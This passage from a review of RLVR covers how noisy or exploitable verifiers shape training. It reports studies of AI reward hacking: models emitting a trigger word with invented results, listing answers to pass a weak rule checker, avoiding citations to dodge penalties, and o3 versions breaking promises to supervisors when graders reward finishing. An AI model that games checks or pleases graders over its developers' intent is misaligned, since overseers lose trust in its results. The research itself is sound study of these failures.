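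The time limit on proof checking also affected what the model learned. Lean had 15 seconds to check each attempt, and a proof that ran out of time earned no reward, even if it was valid. A five-second limit gave the worst results because too many valid proofs timed out. But 15 seconds sometimes worked better than 30, and Kim and Yun suggest that the model learned to write shorter proofs under the stricter limit.

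### How wrong labels change the reward

Let a be the share of bad answers that an oracle wrongly accepts, and w the share of good answers that it wrongly rejects. A good answer then earns 1 − w on average, and a bad one earns a. The difference is

J = 1 − a − w.

If a share q of the model's answers is good, the average reward is

q(1 − w) + (1 − q)a = a + qJ.

Suppose an answer earns 1 if the oracle accepts it and 0 otherwise. GRPO subtracts the average reward for a group of answers to the same prompt from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation. Let q be the share of good answers, and let J be the rate at which the oracle accepts good answers minus the rate at which it accepts bad ones. Before the division, a good answer is left with (1 − q)J on average and a bad one with −qJ, so the gap between them is J. With a perfect oracle, J is 1. If the oracle accepts 10 percent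 of bad answers and rejects 20 percent of good ones, J is 0.7, so the gap is 70 percent as large. If J is zero, good and bad answers earn the same on average, and if J is negative, training favours the bad ones.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this means over a whole training run. In their simplified model, the share p of bad answers changes at the rate

−η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²,

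where η is the learning rate and σ is here the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as J is positive, bad answers eventually disappear, and errors in the labels only slow this down. The last factor is zero when p is 1, so a model that never produces a good answer can't learn from the labels, however accurate they are.

Their experiments on Python problems confirmed that learning reverses when J drops below zero. But according to Gupta and Joshi, the noisy runs didn't catch up with clean training in the time available. At J = 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances. With correct labels, it scored 20.8.

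The formulas assume that errors are random, but lookup errors rarely are. Ovcharov's sparse database lacked roughly a quarter of the laws that models cited, and nearly all of the missing laws were real. If those gaps were random, J would be about 0.75 and training should only be slower. But the database would reject the same specialised laws every time, so a model trained on its labels would probably learn to avoid customs law and cite a few famous articles instead.

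### How much noise is tolerable?

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and reversed some of the test results. When they reversed every result for 20 percent of the groups, the trained model's score stayed within one percentage point of the 89.0 percent it reached with clean labels. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better, so a larger loss is possible. When they reversed the results for 40 percent of the groups, performance dropped substantially.

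Reversing a whole group changes the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability n, the average advantage is

(1 − n)A + n(−A) = (1 − 2n)A,

so 20 percent noise leaves 60 percent of the signal, still pointing the right way. Reversing results for individual answers did more harm. At a rate of only 10 percent, it lowered the best score from 90.0 to 86.4 percent, though this comparison used only two noisy runs.

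Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, challenge earlier reports that a model could learn mathematics almost as well from entirely wrong answer keys as from correct ones. They rechecked those keys and found that at least 16 percent of the supposedly wrong answers were right. After they removed these, the model scored 9 points lower on a standard test than one trained on correct answers, and no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

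The researchers also studied human errors by correcting 372 faulty entries in a sample of 600 questions about writing database queries. Models trained on the original sample were 5 to 12 percent less accurate than models trained on the corrected one.

Gupta and Joshi argue that these results mostly fit together, because the two teams studied different errors. Plesner and colleagues chose afresh which results to reverse each time a question came up, so the errors tended to cancel out. In Zhu and Kang's mathematics data, a model had produced the wrong answers, and a wrong answer key gives the same wrong signal every time.

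This doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also replaced correct answers with the model's own most common wrong ones. In most settings, results stayed close to clean training when up to 30 percent of the answers were wrong. In mathematics and science, Qwen tolerated 70 percent, while Llama got worse at 50 percent. Part of the disagreement may be about wording, since Zhu and Kang's model lost only 1.5 points at 10 percent noise, which other researchers might call "close".

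A model's score can rise even if the labels taught it nothing. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on a mathematics test, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse. When researchers showed the model the first 60 percent of each problem, it could fill in the rest for more than half of them, so it may have seen the test before. Researchers still disagree about why random rewards raised its score.

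### Errors that a model can exploit

A mistake in the checker does the most harm when the model can learn to trigger it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimals, using a checker that also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "python", accuracy collapsed to 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under a correct checker, because the model had learned to write Python-like code followed by a made-up result. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it at the start of mostly sound calculations, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3 percent.

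The checker's initial error rate predicted these outcomes poorly, because the model learned to produce more of whatever the checker wrongly accepted. Another checker accepted answers that were close to the right one. By about the fiftieth step, it accepted nearly everything, so training no longer pushed the model to be more precise. Wrong rejections usually did less damage because the model could learn to avoid them. When the checker rejected correct answers in English, for instance, the model switched to Chinese.

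Models can also exploit checks that nobody sabotaged. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), models had to find a rule such as "trains carrying red cars go east". The checker only tested whether the output sorted the given trains correctly, so a model could pass by listing each train's direction. GPT-5 and other models trained with RLVR did this, while older models such as GPT-4o did not. A stricter checker also tested the output on a logically equivalent version of the task, where a list of particular trains fails but a real rule still works. Training with the stricter checker eliminated the shortcut.

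Weak tests don't always have this effect. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained three model families with ordinary test suites that let some wrong programs through. These didn't become more common, and Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy on separate tests barely changed. Yet close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, which the average scores didn't show.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, suggest why some errors spread and others fade. They trained a very small model to multiply single digits, with a checker that accepted one wrong answer to each of 64 questions. At first, about 13 percent of the model's rewarded answers were wrong. Training reduced that share to 2.5 percent when the accepted wrong answer was different for each question. When it was the same for every question, the share rose to an average of 16 percent, though it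 varied widely between runs. With a learning rate three times as high, the share rose by 60 percentage points on average and increased in all ten runs.

The model uses the same parameters for every question, so training on one question can change its answers to others. If the oracle marks an answer wrong on 63 questions, training on them also makes the model less likely to give that answer on the sixty-fourth. If the oracle marks it right on all 64, training on each question makes the answer more likely on the others.

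Registry lookups accept or reject a package name without considering the prompt, so once an attacker has registered `quickplot`, the lookup accepts it every time. Li and colleagues' result suggests that training could then spread the name widely, although they didn't test packages. Formal proofs have a similar weakness, since a flaw in the software around Lean can let a model earn reward on any theorem, as proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 showed.

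Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show mathematically in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that what developers observe during training, including the rewards, is not, in general, enough to detect wrongly accepted answers. They recommend auditing some answers separately and using the results to correct the training. According to Gupta and Joshi, Egashira and colleagues had a perfect checker but had to use it at every second step to prevent a collapse. Even then, the model kept producing the trigger word.

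### Saying less and pleasing the grader

A model can avoid fabrications by citing nothing. Ovcharov's formula gives an answer without citations a perfect score of 1, although the published averages exclude such answers. If a developer used the formula as a reward, the safest strategy would be never to cite a law. Requiring at least one citation would help only a little, because a model could still get a perfect score by citing one famous article. The fabrication rate for adaptive unlearning also can't show whether a model has started giving fewer names, because it is a share of the names that the model gives.

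A model might also learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that does what its developers intend.

To separate the two, the researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and in the other set the two are reversed. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

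| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as it did after reading ones that said the grader rewards finishing. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also tended to more often match the grader's style preferences, such as which quotation marks to use.

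Højmark and colleagues didn't compare o3 with a model trained on other kinds of reward, so these results don't show that deterministic checks cause reward-seeking. But an accurate lookup wouldn't prevent reward-seeking. A model that names only real packages because it expects a check earns the same reward as one that does so to help the user, and the two may behave differently when the first expects no check.

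### Do the gains reach claims that no oracle can check?

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a plausible cause, since it improves performance on tasks that a program can score. Manrique and colleagues' test of models on Colombian law is consistent with this, as the models rarely invented a law but often cited one that didn't support the claim. But a single test can't show that the gap is growing, and choosing the right law may simply be harder than remembering that a law exists.

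There is good evidence that skills carry over from one checkable task to another. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) trained a model to write programs together with proofs that they work. The model's score on one set of problems rose from 66.1 to 93.5 percent. It also improved on three sets it had never trained on, including one in a proof language it had never seen. The model seems to have learned how to work with proof checkers in general, but all of these tasks had a checker, so the results don't show whether its skills carry over to tasks without one.

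Some methods extend training to questions that a fixed rule can't mark well. Gupta and Joshi describe one, RLPR, which rewards a model for giving a high probability to a reference answer after reasoning about the question. On general questions, this reward separated good answers from bad ones with a score of about 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A fixed rule scored 0.61 and a model judge 0.69. This is some evidence that such questions can be marked more reliably, although somebody still has to write the reference answers.

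Training on lists of marking criteria has had mixed results. In one medical experiment in the survey, a strong model judge scored answers against such a list during training, but judges without the list still preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent of the prompts. In another experiment, a trained model won 89.6 percent of its creative writing comparisons, but partly by producing text that the judge wrongly rated highly. Progress on open-ended tasks is therefore hard to measure, and so is the size of the gap.

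Training on checkable tasks can also damage other abilities. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a small Llama model's score on a set of science questions fell from 73.9 to 43.9 percent after it was trained with faulty mathematics rewards.

A direct test would train one copy of a model on correct oracle labels and another on random ones, then have experts grade both on questions with no registry or answer key. None of the experiments with package names, Ukrainian laws or Lean proofs included such a test. Adaptive unlearning would be a good place to start, because it changed the smaller model's responses to ordinary instructions about twelve times as much as it changed the model's code. Spracklen and colleagues measured the size of that change but didn't test whether the responses had become more accurate.
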